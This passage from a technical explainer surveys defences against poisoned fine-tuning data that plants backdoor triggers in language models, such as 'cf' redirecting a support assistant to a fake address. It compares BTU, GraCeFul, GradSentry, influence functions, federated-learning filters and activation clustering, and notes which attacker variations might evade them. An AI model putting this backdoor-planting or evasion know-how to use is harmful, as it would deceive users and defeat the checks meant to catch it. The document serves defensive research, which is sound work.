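3. Take the tokens flagged in round 2 out of the data and repeat round 2. With the most obvious tokens gone, parts of a more complicated trigger can rise to the top.

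A token is a suspect if any round flags it. BERT has 30,522 tokens, and each round flags about 1,526 of them whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the three rounds together can produce up to 4,578 suspects.

BTU then removes information from the suspect tokens' rows. Each row in BERT has 768 numbers. If a number changed by at least the average distance that whole rows moved, BTU replaces it with the corresponding number from the row for the padding token, a filler that carries no meaning. BTU keeps smaller changes, which preserves some of what the row contributed to the real task. The defender then trains the repaired model for three passes on a small amount of clean data, at a very low learning rate.

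An inserted-sentence attack worked 4.9% of the time after Jiang and colleagues replaced the suspect rows with the padding token's values, but 99.9% of the time when they restored the rows to their values from before fine-tuning. This is probably because the other layers had also learned to react to the trigger, and its original row still set off that reaction while the padding values did not.

The same thing probably explains a weakness of E-PUR, which restores the original values of the 200 highest-scoring rows. Zhang and colleagues added it to a defence called fine-pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero and then trains the model on clean data. The average success rate dropped from 100% to about 11% for three attacks that had tampered with the trigger's row directly, but stayed at 100% for four attacks that had only trained the model on poisoned examples. How far a row has moved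 can therefore reveal the trigger even when restoring the row doesn't weaken the backdoor.

### How well BTU worked

Jiang and colleagues tested BTU on BERT with three datasets: SST-2, OLID (offensive language) and AG News (headlines in four categories). They poisoned 10% of the data with one of four triggers. One was a rare word, such as "cf", and another was the sentence "I watched a 3D movie". The other two, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure, had no fixed wording. The table gives attack success rates without a defence and with BTU.

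| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | 100% → 6.0% | 100% → 4.0% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% → 5.5% | 100% → 5.2% | 100% → 1.6% |
| Biblical style | 54.7% → 6.8% | 52.3% → 5.3% | 73.7% → 11.5% |
| Sentence structure | 90.5% → 24.4% | 97.6% → 12.8% | 100% → 37.4% |

Accuracy on clean text never fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. When the triggers are inserted words or sentences, little of the backdoor is left to remove. A clean SST-2 classifier gets about 9% of reviews wrong, so an attack success rate of 6% may not be due to a backdoor.

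Although BTU is based on single tokens, it surprisingly also works against triggers that are a style or a sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues found that these triggers rely partly on particular words, since sentences with the poisoned structure often contain "when" or "if". The structure trigger was still the hardest for BTU on every dataset.

Of the ten defences compared, BTU had the lowest attack success rate on SST-2 for all four triggers. On OLID, another defence did better against the inserted sentence, but only by reducing the classifier's accuracy to 62%. The more important exception is AG News, where CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations, cut the success rate of the style attack to 2.5% and the structure attack to 3.9%, though its accuracy was two to three points lower than BTU's.

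On SST-2, round 1 alone reduced the rare-word attack to 17.2% and the structure attack to 29.9%. Round 2 alone worked better against the rare-word attack (7.8%) but worse against the structure attack (37.5%), perhaps because a model without its middle layers cannot represent sentence structure well.

The share of tokens to flag is a trade-off, as another test on SST-2 shows.

| Share flagged per round | Inserted sentence: attack success | Inserted sentence: accuracy | Sentence structure: attack success | Sentence structure: accuracy |
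| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 5.9% | 91.1% | 37.9% | 90.6% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 91.0% | 24.8% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 87.6% | 16.0% | 89.7% |

Going from 5% to 10% helps only against the structure trigger, and it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points in the inserted-sentence test. This is probably partly because training can also push a useful word's weights in a consistent direction. "Terrible" nearly always comes with a negative label, so its weights will move much like a trigger's, and a longer list of suspected triggers will include more such words.

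### Less poison and larger models

A 10% poison rate is a hundred times the rate in the running example. Jiang and colleagues also found that the lowest rate at which the inserted sentence still worked more than 90% of the time on SST-2 was 0.7%, or about 48 of the 6,920 training sentences. At that rate, BTU reduced the attack success rate from 92.4% to 7.4%. The best of six competing defenses reduced it to 38.3%, and the other five left it at 89% or higher.

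This is good evidence that the signal can appear with little poison, since 48 examples is fewer than the 100 in the running example. But the dataset has only about 130,000 words, in sentences averaging 19 words, and many of BERT's tokens probably never occur in it. It is easier for a token to rank in the top 5% when much of the vocabulary has barely moved. In 20 million tokens of customer conversations, far more tokens would move, making it harder for "cf" to rank that high.

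BTU also worked on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, at a 10% poison rate on SST-2. The attack success rate after BTU was 5.2% when the trigger was an inserted sentence and 22.1% when it was a sentence structure, close to the BERT results. BTU did less well on the smaller GPT-2, where the rates were 25.8% and 30.0%, so model size doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

Unlike all of these, a support assistant writes replies; even the Llama 2 test was about sorting reviews. Rounds 2 and 3 would not carry over as they stand, because a language model without its middle layers predicts each token from the one just before it and cannot connect "cf" in the customer's message with an address in the reply. Only round 1 makes sense for a support assistant. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether BTU works for more advanced language models.

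### When every weight trains

A company that fine-tunes all the weights already has the embedding rows from before and after, so it can subtract them, but the signal is much weaker than when only the embeddings are trained. In the rare-word attack on BERT, Jiang and colleagues found that trigger rows moved almost 0.1 further than clean rows when only the embeddings were trainable, but only 0.01 further when all the weights were. The backdoor worked in both cases.

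One would expect this from the gradient. When the other layers are frozen, the model has to fit the poisoned examples mostly by changing the trigger's own rows, so those rows keep moving until the examples fit. When all the layers train, the layers above can learn to respond to "cf" without much change to its row. As the loss on the poisoned examples falls, the gradient on the row shrinks.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether trigger rows move only because an attacker inserts the trigger so often. They inserted the trigger into 10% of the examples without changing their labels. The rows moved significantly further when the labels changed too, so frequency alone does not explain the movement.

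### What Adam changes

The √m rule assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average ḡ of the gradient and another, v̄, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by

−η · ḡ / (√v̄ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Consider a token that turns up in m of N steps, with a gradient of size g each time. Its v̄ settles near g² · m/N, so each occurrence moves a weight in the row by about η · √(N/m) in total. Multiplying by m for aligned pushes and by √m for unrelated ones gives

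aligned: η · √(mN)  unrelated: η · √N

In the unrelated case, how far a row's weights move no longer depends on the number of occurrences. Adam corrects for frequency by itself, so ordinary rows should all move about equally far. In the running example, with 3,125 steps, 98 of which contain poison, the weights in the "cf" row move about 553η and those in a common word's row about 56η, a tenfold gap where the first table showed a tie.

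*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) measured v̄ during training and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, as this argument requires. The paper analysed gradients from the model's output side, so applying its result to input rows is an extrapolation.

Adam overcorrects for very rare tokens. At the common setting, v̄ averages over about 1,000 steps, and a token that occurs once can move its row by up to 32η. That is more than half the distance a common word's row moves, compared with a hundredth under plain gradient descent. The row for a surname that appears in four similar conversations could move farther than that of any common word. A defender should therefore not also divide by √m under Adam, because that would favour rare tokens a second time. Comparing "cf" with other tokens that occur about 100 times is safe under either optimiser.

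AdamW adds weight decay, which multiplies every row by 1 − ηλ at each step, including the rows of absent tokens. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports that some unused rows shrank to a length of about 10⁻¹² over a full pretraining run. Fine-tuning is far shorter, so rows shrink much less. At a constant learning rate of 0.00002 and λ = 0.1, 3,125 steps shrink a row by 0.6%. A row of length 1 therefore moves by 0.006, which is small but still matters when compared with a gap of 0.01. The defender can remove this effect by shrinking the original rows by the same factor before subtracting them from the fine-tuned rows.

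### Shared input and output embeddings

To predict the next token, a model compares its final activation h with one output row for each token in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the input embedding rows as output rows to save memory. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share these rows, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models that share them, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among those that don't.

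In a model that shares, each row k gets a further gradient at every reply position:

(pₖ − yₖ) · h

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives token k, and yₖ is 1 if k is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. No pₖ is exactly zero, so every row has a nonzero gradient and moves at every step, even if its token is absent. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a model with shared embeddings from scratch, about 70% of the gradient on the rows during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

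Under plain gradient descent this would hardly matter for "cf", which never occurs in a reply and has a tiny pₖ. But Adam scales small gradients up. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows how a rare token's output weights keep drifting between its appearances, because v̄ shrinks while the token is absent and the steps grow. In the extreme case, where the small gradients all point the same way, a row's weights could move by η at each of the 3,125 steps, for a total of more than five times the distance of "cf".

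Much of this drift should be common to all tokens the model rarely writes. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models have barely trained on, uses the average row of unused tokens as a reference point. A defender could similarly subtract the average movement of tokens absent from the data. Some drift would remain, since Kar finds that rare tokens also drift individually.

The output gradient can also help the defender. For a token of the fake address, pₖ − yₖ starts near −1, and all 100 poisoned replies push its output row in a similar direction. A search for unusual movement in the output rows could reveal the address even if "cf" remained hidden. The BERT experiments provide little evidence about this, because a classifier predicts labels and doesn't use its token rows for output.

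### Frozen embeddings

LoRA normally leaves the embedding rows frozen, so subtracting checkpoints gives no ranking of tokens. The trigger still leaves traces in the weights that did train. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) froze the embeddings of small models and trained the other weights on data in which 12.5% of examples carried a trigger phrase. Khilar then measured how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token. The raw scores were nearly useless because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave high scores to many of the same tokens (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same model. With this comparison, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models.

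Comparing embedding distances with those from clean fine-tunes would also help, because a common word whose embedding shifts slightly in the same way in every customer-support run would no longer look unusual. But a high rank still isn't proof of an attack. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control model on the same triggered prompts with normal answers, and a similar method ranked the trigger just as high.

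A company that has the data can instead train the embeddings alone, as BTU does in round 1, in a run used only for detection. With LoRA, this is the only way to get a signal from the embedding rows. It is also worthwhile after full fine-tuning, given the tenfold difference in the gap. If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the company should first make a separate copy of the rows for the input and train only that copy, so that the output gradient doesn't affect it. The run takes about two thirds as much computation as a normal pass, because the gradient still has to pass back through every layer to reach the rows, but it needs much less memory.

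## What the gradient of one example shows

The movement of an embedding row can point to "cf", but it combines the effects of every example that contains the token. The gradient of a single conversation shows the effect of that conversation alone, and a defender can compute it before training begins.

A weight update is no substitute, because it combines a whole batch, and nobody can recover one conversation's share from the new weights.

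To isolate each conversation's gradient, the defender runs the conversation through the base model in a batch of one and records the gradient without updating the weights. All 100,000 gradients are then computed at the same weights, so they can be compared directly. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 131 million weights (32,000 rows of 4,096), and the gradient has one number for each. At two bytes per number, 100,000 such gradients would fill 26 terabytes, so every practical method compresses them heavily.

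### Why poison can stand out before training

The output layer is the full set of output rows, so its gradient stacks the row gradients given earlier into one matrix. For a reply of T tokens, leaving out the constant 1/T, it is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the final activation at position t, pₜ is the vector of the model's probabilities for all tokens at that position, and eₜ is the vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Tokens that the model already predicts well add almost nothing to the sum.

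The ten address tokens add large entries to the gradient in the same ten or so rows for all 100 poisoned conversations, so the gradients of these conversations should resemble one another before the model has learned anything about the attack. A clean reply with a one-off part number may have an equally high loss, but the large entries in its gradient are in other rows. The gradients of the 60 replies about the recalled part number would also form a tight group.

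The trigger affects this gradient only through hₜ, so a detector that uses the output layer responds mostly to what the attacker wants the model to write, and much less to "cf".

### Grouping the gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, introduced GraCeFul, which works as follows:

1. Compute the output layer's gradient for each training example.
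2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, from slow to fast, much as JPEG compression does with a photograph. Keep the slowest eighth in each dimension, or 1/64 of the numbers.
3. Reduce the remaining two million numbers to 32 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples vary most.
4. Merge the most similar examples into groups, then merge the groups, until two are left. Similarity here is the cosine between two examples' 32 numbers.
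5. Discard the smaller group as poison.

GraCeFul uses the transform because of earlier evidence that networks learn a backdoor, which maps many inputs to one output, faster than ordinary answers, and that the difference appears at low frequencies. But that evidence is about what happens during training, and GraCeFul uses gradients from before training. The order of tokens in a vocabulary also has little to do with their meaning, so it is unclear what a low-frequency component across the rows would represent. The shared output tokens seem a simpler explanation for the grouping, and if so, the transform may mainly compress the gradients.

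The choice of layer matters more than the choice of clustering algorithm. Wu and colleagues got equally good protection with three clustering algorithms, and also when they used the gradient of a small LoRA matrix in the last layer. When they used the corresponding matrix in the first layer, filtering mostly failed, and the three attacks they tried still worked 60 to 99% of the time.

GraCeFul always divides the data into two groups, even when none of it is poisoned. In the running example, the largest division among the 100,000 support conversations might be between billing and technical questions, and the method would then discard all the conversations in one of those groups. It also has to compare about five billion pairs of conversations.

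### Scoring each gradient on its own

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid these comparisons by giving each gradient a score based on its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and a singular value is the strength of one such pattern. GradSentry takes the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns, finds the 16 largest singular values σ₁ … σ₁₆, and computes their normalised entropy:

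qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(1/log 16) · Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

The entropy score is 0 when one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry treats a high score as a sign of poison. For example, a gradient with one singular value of 85 and fifteen of 1 has shares of 0.85 and 0.01, so its score is (0.138 + 0.691)/2.773 = 0.30. A second gradient with the same total, but with eight singular values of 10 and eight of 2.5, has shares of 0.1 and 0.025 and a score of (1.842 + 0.738)/2.773 = 0.93.

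To set the threshold, it draws a smooth curve through the distribution of all the scores. If the curve has two clear peaks, the threshold is the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. Otherwise it uses a fixed value of 0.7. With 100 poisoned conversations among 100,000, the second peak would be tiny and might look no different from a bump in the clean scores, so the company could easily end up using 0.7.

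### How the two methods compare

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets. WebQA has 3,401 training questions, and FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ have 5,000 each. They poisoned 10% of each dataset with one of four triggers: rare words such as "cf", an inserted sentence, separate words placed in two parts of the prompt, or a biblical style. They also ran the clustering defence CUBE. The table averages the results over the four triggers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

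| Dataset | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQA | 100% | 51.7% | 89.1% | 94.2% | 100% | 71.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 99.3% | 37.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| NQ | 100% | 53.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 97.6% |

GradSentry flagged every poisoned example, but nearly half of the examples it flagged on WebQA were clean. GraCeFul flagged almost no clean questions there but left 35 to 39 poisoned ones in the data. The attack still failed on models trained on the remaining data, so in this setup the leftover poisoned questions were too few for it to work. GradSentry was faster, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At that speed, the support company could score all its conversations in about an hour, though long replies would take longer.

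GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poison rate from 1 to 90%. Its average F1 was 82.4% at rates of 5% and below, and 98.8% above 50%, where GraCeFul fails because the poison is no longer the smaller group. A 1% rate means 34 to 50 poisoned questions, fewer than the 100 in the running example, but mixed with far less clean data. Forced grouping can discard a lot of clean data when there is no poison. On unpoisoned WebQA, GraCeFul threw away 48% of the data, compared with 11% for GradSentry.

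Six other models showed the same separation on FreebaseQA, but the best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral and often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. A fallback of 0.7 would therefore flag more clean data on some models than on others. The score also depends on which weight matrix is used. GradSentry worked well with the output layer and several last-layer matrices, but poorly with LoRA matrices, including last-layer ones similar to those GraCeFul could use.

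### Is the entropy measuring the length of the answer?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example reinforces directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one must both preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the malicious output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The formula for G suggests a simpler explanation based on reply length. Each reply token adds one rank-one matrix to G, so for a reply of T tokens, G has at most T nonzero singular values.

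If training computes the loss only on the answer, as fine-tuning usually does, a five-token answer can score at most log 5 / log 16 = 0.58. Clean answers in all four datasets average about five tokens, according to Wu and colleagues. The attacker's text adds roughly a dozen more, which allows a score close to 1. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to about seven equal singular values, so it would separate these two lengths fairly well. The overlap on WebQA is consistent with this, since its questions often have several correct answers and the training data lists them one after another, which makes the clean answers longer.

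A fair test would compare poisoned and clean answers of the same length. The support company's data would allow this, because its replies run to 40 tokens or more with or without a fake address. Many clean replies could then score high, and length would no longer help to identify the poison. GradSentry could also miss very short poisoned answers. In the James Bond attack, the poisoned answer is a label such as "positive". With one token for the label and one to end the answer, the score cannot exceed 0.25, which is too low to be flagged.

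All four attacks in the comparison also add the same text, word for word, after the correct answer: an invitation to click a malicious link for more information. The output layer's gradient depends mostly on the output, so changing the trigger hardly changes the test. GradSentry's F1 on FreebaseQA was 99.8% for the rare words and 99.9% for each of the other three triggers. The 16 results are therefore closer to tests of one attack on four datasets than to 16 independent tests.

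This leaves out many plausible attacks. The attacker could replace the answer with a wrong one of similar length, vary the wording, or slant the opinion a reply expresses. Because the years in *PoisonForge* vary, the large gradient entries would be in different rows from one example to the next, which should make grouping harder.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. The attacker adds ordinary sentences to the prompt and keeps half or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. Recall remained 100%, but the fixed text still appeared in full, so the test doesn't show whether length or content determines the score. They leave untested a stronger attack that searches directly for poisoned text with low entropy.

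### Estimating what one example changed

A gradient's direction or entropy does not measure how much an example affects the finished model. Removing the example, retraining and comparing the two models measures this directly, but the support company would need 100,000 training runs to do it for every example. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the weights that minimise it. To reduce the weight of an example z, minimise J(θ) − ε · L(z) instead, where ε = 1/N removes z completely. For small ε, the new minimum is approximately

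θ* + ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of z and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves around θ*. Removing z then changes the loss on a test input q by about

(1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Let q be a message containing "cf", with the fake address as its reply. A large positive value means that removing z would make the fake address less likely, so z probably helped to install the backdoor. Without H⁻¹, the expression is the dot product of two gradients. This resembles GraCeFul's comparison, except that one of the two examples is the behaviour the defender wants to explain.

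For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. Anthropic researchers did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a proper minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks, so researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of H before inverting it.

A defender who has seen the assistant send someone to a fake page can use that reply as q, but one who has seen nothing unusual has no obvious q to choose. For the second case, *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) proposes averaging each training example's influence over a set of test inputs, then repeating the calculation after adding words meant to reverse the meaning, such as "Sorry NOT". The influence of a normal example should change sign. Li flags examples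 whose influence is strong and keeps its sign, on the theory that a poisoned example responds to the trigger regardless of what the rest of the text means.

Li tried this on T5-small, a small language model, with 50,000 training examples, of which 1,000 linked James Bond to positive labels. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, giving a precision of 3.5% and a recall of 2.3%. Random picks would have had a precision of 2%. Wan and colleagues' high-loss rule did even worse in this test, since none of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss were poisoned.

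Li reports that retraining without the 653 examples brought the model's share of positive answers back to near the clean level. It is hard to credit the detector with this, because 977 poisoned examples were still in the data. Retraining without 653 randomly chosen examples would help show whether the change was due to chance. The test inputs were also the 100 with the highest concentration of trigger words. Li justifies this choice by arguing that people would trace harmful outputs back from real use. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment tests the method as a way to investigate a known problem.

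The results were better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li poisoned 1% of the training examples so that the model answered "James Bond always wins" when that name appeared. Li used the first 100 test problems without selecting them for the trigger. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples and 15 of the top 100 were poisoned. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the attack stopped working. But the method is sensitive to wording. The phrase "Do NOT calculate" failed to reverse the influence of ordinary examples, so a defender would have to find a suitable phrase for each kind of task.

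### When the updates come from many contributors

Sometimes the defender never sees the examples. In *federated learning*, several organisations fine-tune a shared model on their own private data. Each sends its weight update to a central server, which averages the updates and sends back the new model. The server can compare the contributors' updates, but each update already combines the effects of that contributor's clean and poisoned examples.

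Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, start from the idea that malicious contributors with the same goal will send unusually similar updates. FedGraph computes the cosine between every pair of updates and links two contributors if it exceeds 0.8. It then describes each contributor by three numbers:

- *degree*, the number of contributors it links to;
- *betweenness*, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others;
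- *closeness*, which is high when its paths to all the others are short.

A clustering algorithm looks for a group containing more than half of the contributors and gives everyone outside it zero weight in the average. In one round with four malicious contributors out of ten, each malicious contributor was linked only to the other three, and the six honest ones had no links.

In tests on Llama-2-7B, four of the ten contributors were malicious and poisoned half of their data to plant a backdoor that made the model respond with abuse. FedGraph excluded 95.5% of malicious contributors and 2.3% of honest ones, averaged over five kinds of trigger. Two older defences excluded fewer than a quarter of the malicious contributors and about half of the honest ones.

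With only one malicious contributor, FedGraph's detection rate fell to 30 to 40%, because a lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble. Chen and colleagues reply that such an attacker achieves little, with an attack success rate of about 10% on average even without a defence. However, one trigger, made of several words that must appear together, worked 37% of the time. FedGraph also caught only 17% of attackers when there were three of them using a trigger that gives the current year, and the attack worked 34% of the time, slightly more than without FedGraph.

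The fine-tuned models also wrote poor text. Perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and more than 250,000 with plain averaging, so it is unclear how well these detection rates would hold for a model anyone would deploy. The differences between honest contributors came from the lengths of their texts. Two honest companies in the same line of business might send much more similar updates, and FedGraph could misclassify them as colluding attackers.

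Comparing contributors cannot work if every contributor is honest and has collected a little poison from the same public source. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *ProtegoFed* and found that such defences usually failed to stop the attack, which often still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Running GraCeFul separately at each contributor did not solve the problem either. When they divided WebQA among ten contributors, GraCeFul found 49% of the poisoned examples in the rare-word attack on a Llama model. Each contributor had about 340 questions, 34 of them poisoned, which was apparently too few for reliable grouping.

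ProtegoFed lets contributors find poisoned examples together without sharing their data. Each contributor clusters its own per-example gradients and sends the server the average of its largest cluster. The server clusters these averages and sends back the centre of the main cluster. Each contributor then adds this centre to its gradients as an extra point, clusters them again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the centre. With 25 contributors and 10% of the data poisoned, this detected 92 to 100% of the poisoned examples.

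One of the paper's experiments used two attackers with different triggers and outputs. Poison made up 70% of the data at six in ten contributors, split between the two attackers. Recall was 98.8% with the shared centre and 11.1% without it. Each attacker used only one output, so the test does not cover poison whose wording varies.

Zhao and colleagues also compared gradients from different parts of the model, again on WebQA. Recall was 54% with the embedding rows, where the trigger enters, 76% with the output layer, and 100% with one of the LoRA matrices in the last layer. This is further evidence that per-example gradients reveal the malicious output more readily than the trigger. The other LoRA matrix in that layer gave only 37%. They attribute this to its random starting values, but a simpler explanation is that its gradient contains the first matrix as a factor, and the first matrix starts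 at zero. Before training, the second matrix's gradient is therefore zero for every example, clean or poisoned.

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server so that nobody can reconstruct private data from them. *IndexGuard* (2026) points out that this also hides the information that most defences rely on. In its method, contributors report only which parts of their updates changed most, and the server looks for suspicious patterns in those reports.

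## Activation clusters tied to a token

The gradient of one poisoned conversation mostly reflects what the attacker wants the model to write. Activations also depend on the customer's message, so a defender can use them to connect the fake address with "cf". Collecting them needs no backward pass, and storing one activation of 4,096 numbers per conversation takes about 0.8 gigabytes for all 100,000 conversations, at two bytes per number.

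Write h(x) for the activation that the model computes for example x at a chosen layer and position. Take a group of examples and split it into two parts. The parts are clusters if activations within each part lie closer to one another than to those in the other part. The *silhouette score* is a common measure of this. For one example, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own part, and b its mean distance to the members of the other part. Its silhouette is

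(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score of the split is the average of the scores of all the examples. It is near 1 when the two clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. A negative score means that, on average, examples lie closer to the other cluster than to their own.

A defender still has to decide which examples to group together. With a classifier, the defender can group by label and look for odd examples among, say, all the reviews marked "negative". The defender can also treat the whole dataset as one group. A token-specific cluster comes from a group that contains only the examples with one particular token.

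Most published methods group by label or use whole examples from the full dataset. Many come from image recognition. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) covers only classifiers, partly because most of the literature was about them.

Guo and colleagues distinguish the share of poison in the whole dataset from its share within one class. The same distinction applies to tokens. In the running example, poison is 0.1% of the data but 100% of the "cf" group if no clean conversation contains "cf". Suppose instead that the company sells cameras and 900 clean conversations mention "cf cards", a type of memory card. Poison is then 10% of the "cf" group, still a hundred times its share of the whole dataset.

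### Building the token-specific version

To apply the idea to a language model, a defender can take these steps for each token that occurs often enough to form a cluster:

1. Collect the examples that contain the token.
2. Run them through the fine-tuned model and record the activations at one layer, either at the token itself or at the end of the prompt.
3. Check whether the group splits into separate clusters.
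4. Compare the group with matched examples that lack the token.

The comparison in step 4 matters most when a trigger has no clean uses. All 100 "cf" conversations are then poisoned, so the group contains no clean conversations for them to separate from.

It also matters where in the text the activations are recorded. Models that generate text usually process it from left to right, so the activation at "cf" depends on the words before it but not on the rest of the message. It will look much the same at every "cf", with or without a backdoor. The end of the prompt is usually a better place, because the model has processed the whole message by then. But if every reply opens with the same polite sentence, the model may not yet represent the address at that point. A defender can then also record activations inside the reply, for example just before the tokens that had the highest loss under the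 base model.

The closest match for a conversation is the same conversation without the token. Write xᵢ∖v for conversation i with token v deleted. The effect of the token is

dᵢ = h(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ∖v)

One measure of this effect's consistency is the length of the average dᵢ divided by the average length of the dᵢ. This ratio is 1 if deleting the token always has the same effect, and about 0.1 for 100 unrelated effects. If the token triggers a backdoor, the dᵢ should be long and consistent. Deleting an ordinary word also has a partly consistent effect, so the defender should compare "cf" with other tokens of similar frequency. Deletion can also leave odd sentences. Comparing with real conversations that lack the token but have a similar topic and length avoids this, but those conversations differ in other ways.

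The methods below use other groupings, so their results are only indirect evidence for this version. They still help explain when poisoned examples form clusters and what can hide them.

### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They argued that a classifier gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. For example, it labels an ordinary bad review "negative" because of words like "dull", but labels a poisoned good review "negative" because it contains the trigger.

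Their method works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run the training examples through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label, and reduce each one to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which rewrites the data as a mixture of statistically independent parts.
4. Split each group in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
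5. Test whether one of the two clusters is poison.

K-means returns two clusters even for clean data, so a final test is needed to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three. The first compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes split fairly evenly in their experiments, at worst 70 to 30. The second uses the silhouette score, with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, although two of their ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The third, which was the most reliable, trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. The new model mostly gives clean examples their existing label, but it gives poisoned ones the label of the class the attacker took them from.

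In their text experiment, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and put them in the training set labelled "negative". The method separated these reviews from the real negative ones without error, in clusters of 479 and 4,798. The silhouette score was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the same class without poison, and a new model trained without the removed reviews classified 95% of them as positive. Chen and colleagues also extracted the typical words of each cluster. The smaller cluster's list contained the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews, so a person could spot both the trigger and the wrong labels.

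The support company's problem is harder. The film review data had nearly five times as many poisoned examples, which made up 9% of their group. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the separation depends on the poisoned examples being mislabeled. Poisoned reviews still resemble positive reviews, and the classifier has to distinguish positive from negative for its normal task. Poisoned support conversations don't come from a different class.

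### Spectral Signatures

In the same year, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed ranking the examples along a single direction instead of splitting them into clusters. Suppose a share ε of a group is poison. Let Σ_C and Σ_P be the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned activations, which describe how much each set varies in every direction, and let Δ be the difference between their averages. The covariance of the whole group is

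Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_C + ε Σ_P + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages and none at right angles to it. If this is large enough, the direction v in which the group varies most will point roughly from the clean examples to the poisoned ones. Each example then gets the outlier score

τᵢ = ((h(xᵢ) − h̄) · v)²

where h̄ is the group's average activation. For each label, the defender removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have added, and trains again.

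The formula shows how much grouping by token could help the camera company. Suppose clean activations have a variance of at most σ² in any direction, and the poisoned "cf" conversations lie 10σ from the clean ones. Among all 100,000 conversations, ε is 0.001, so the poison adds a variance of only about 0.1σ² along the direction separating poisoned from clean conversations. Among the 1,000 conversations with "cf", ε is 0.1 and the poison adds 9σ², which should make that direction the one with the most variance.

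Tran and colleagues also prove that the method reliably separates the two sets if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each set. The required distance is about 77σ for the whole dataset and 7.7σ for the "cf" group. They did not try to find the best constant, so smaller distances may be enough.

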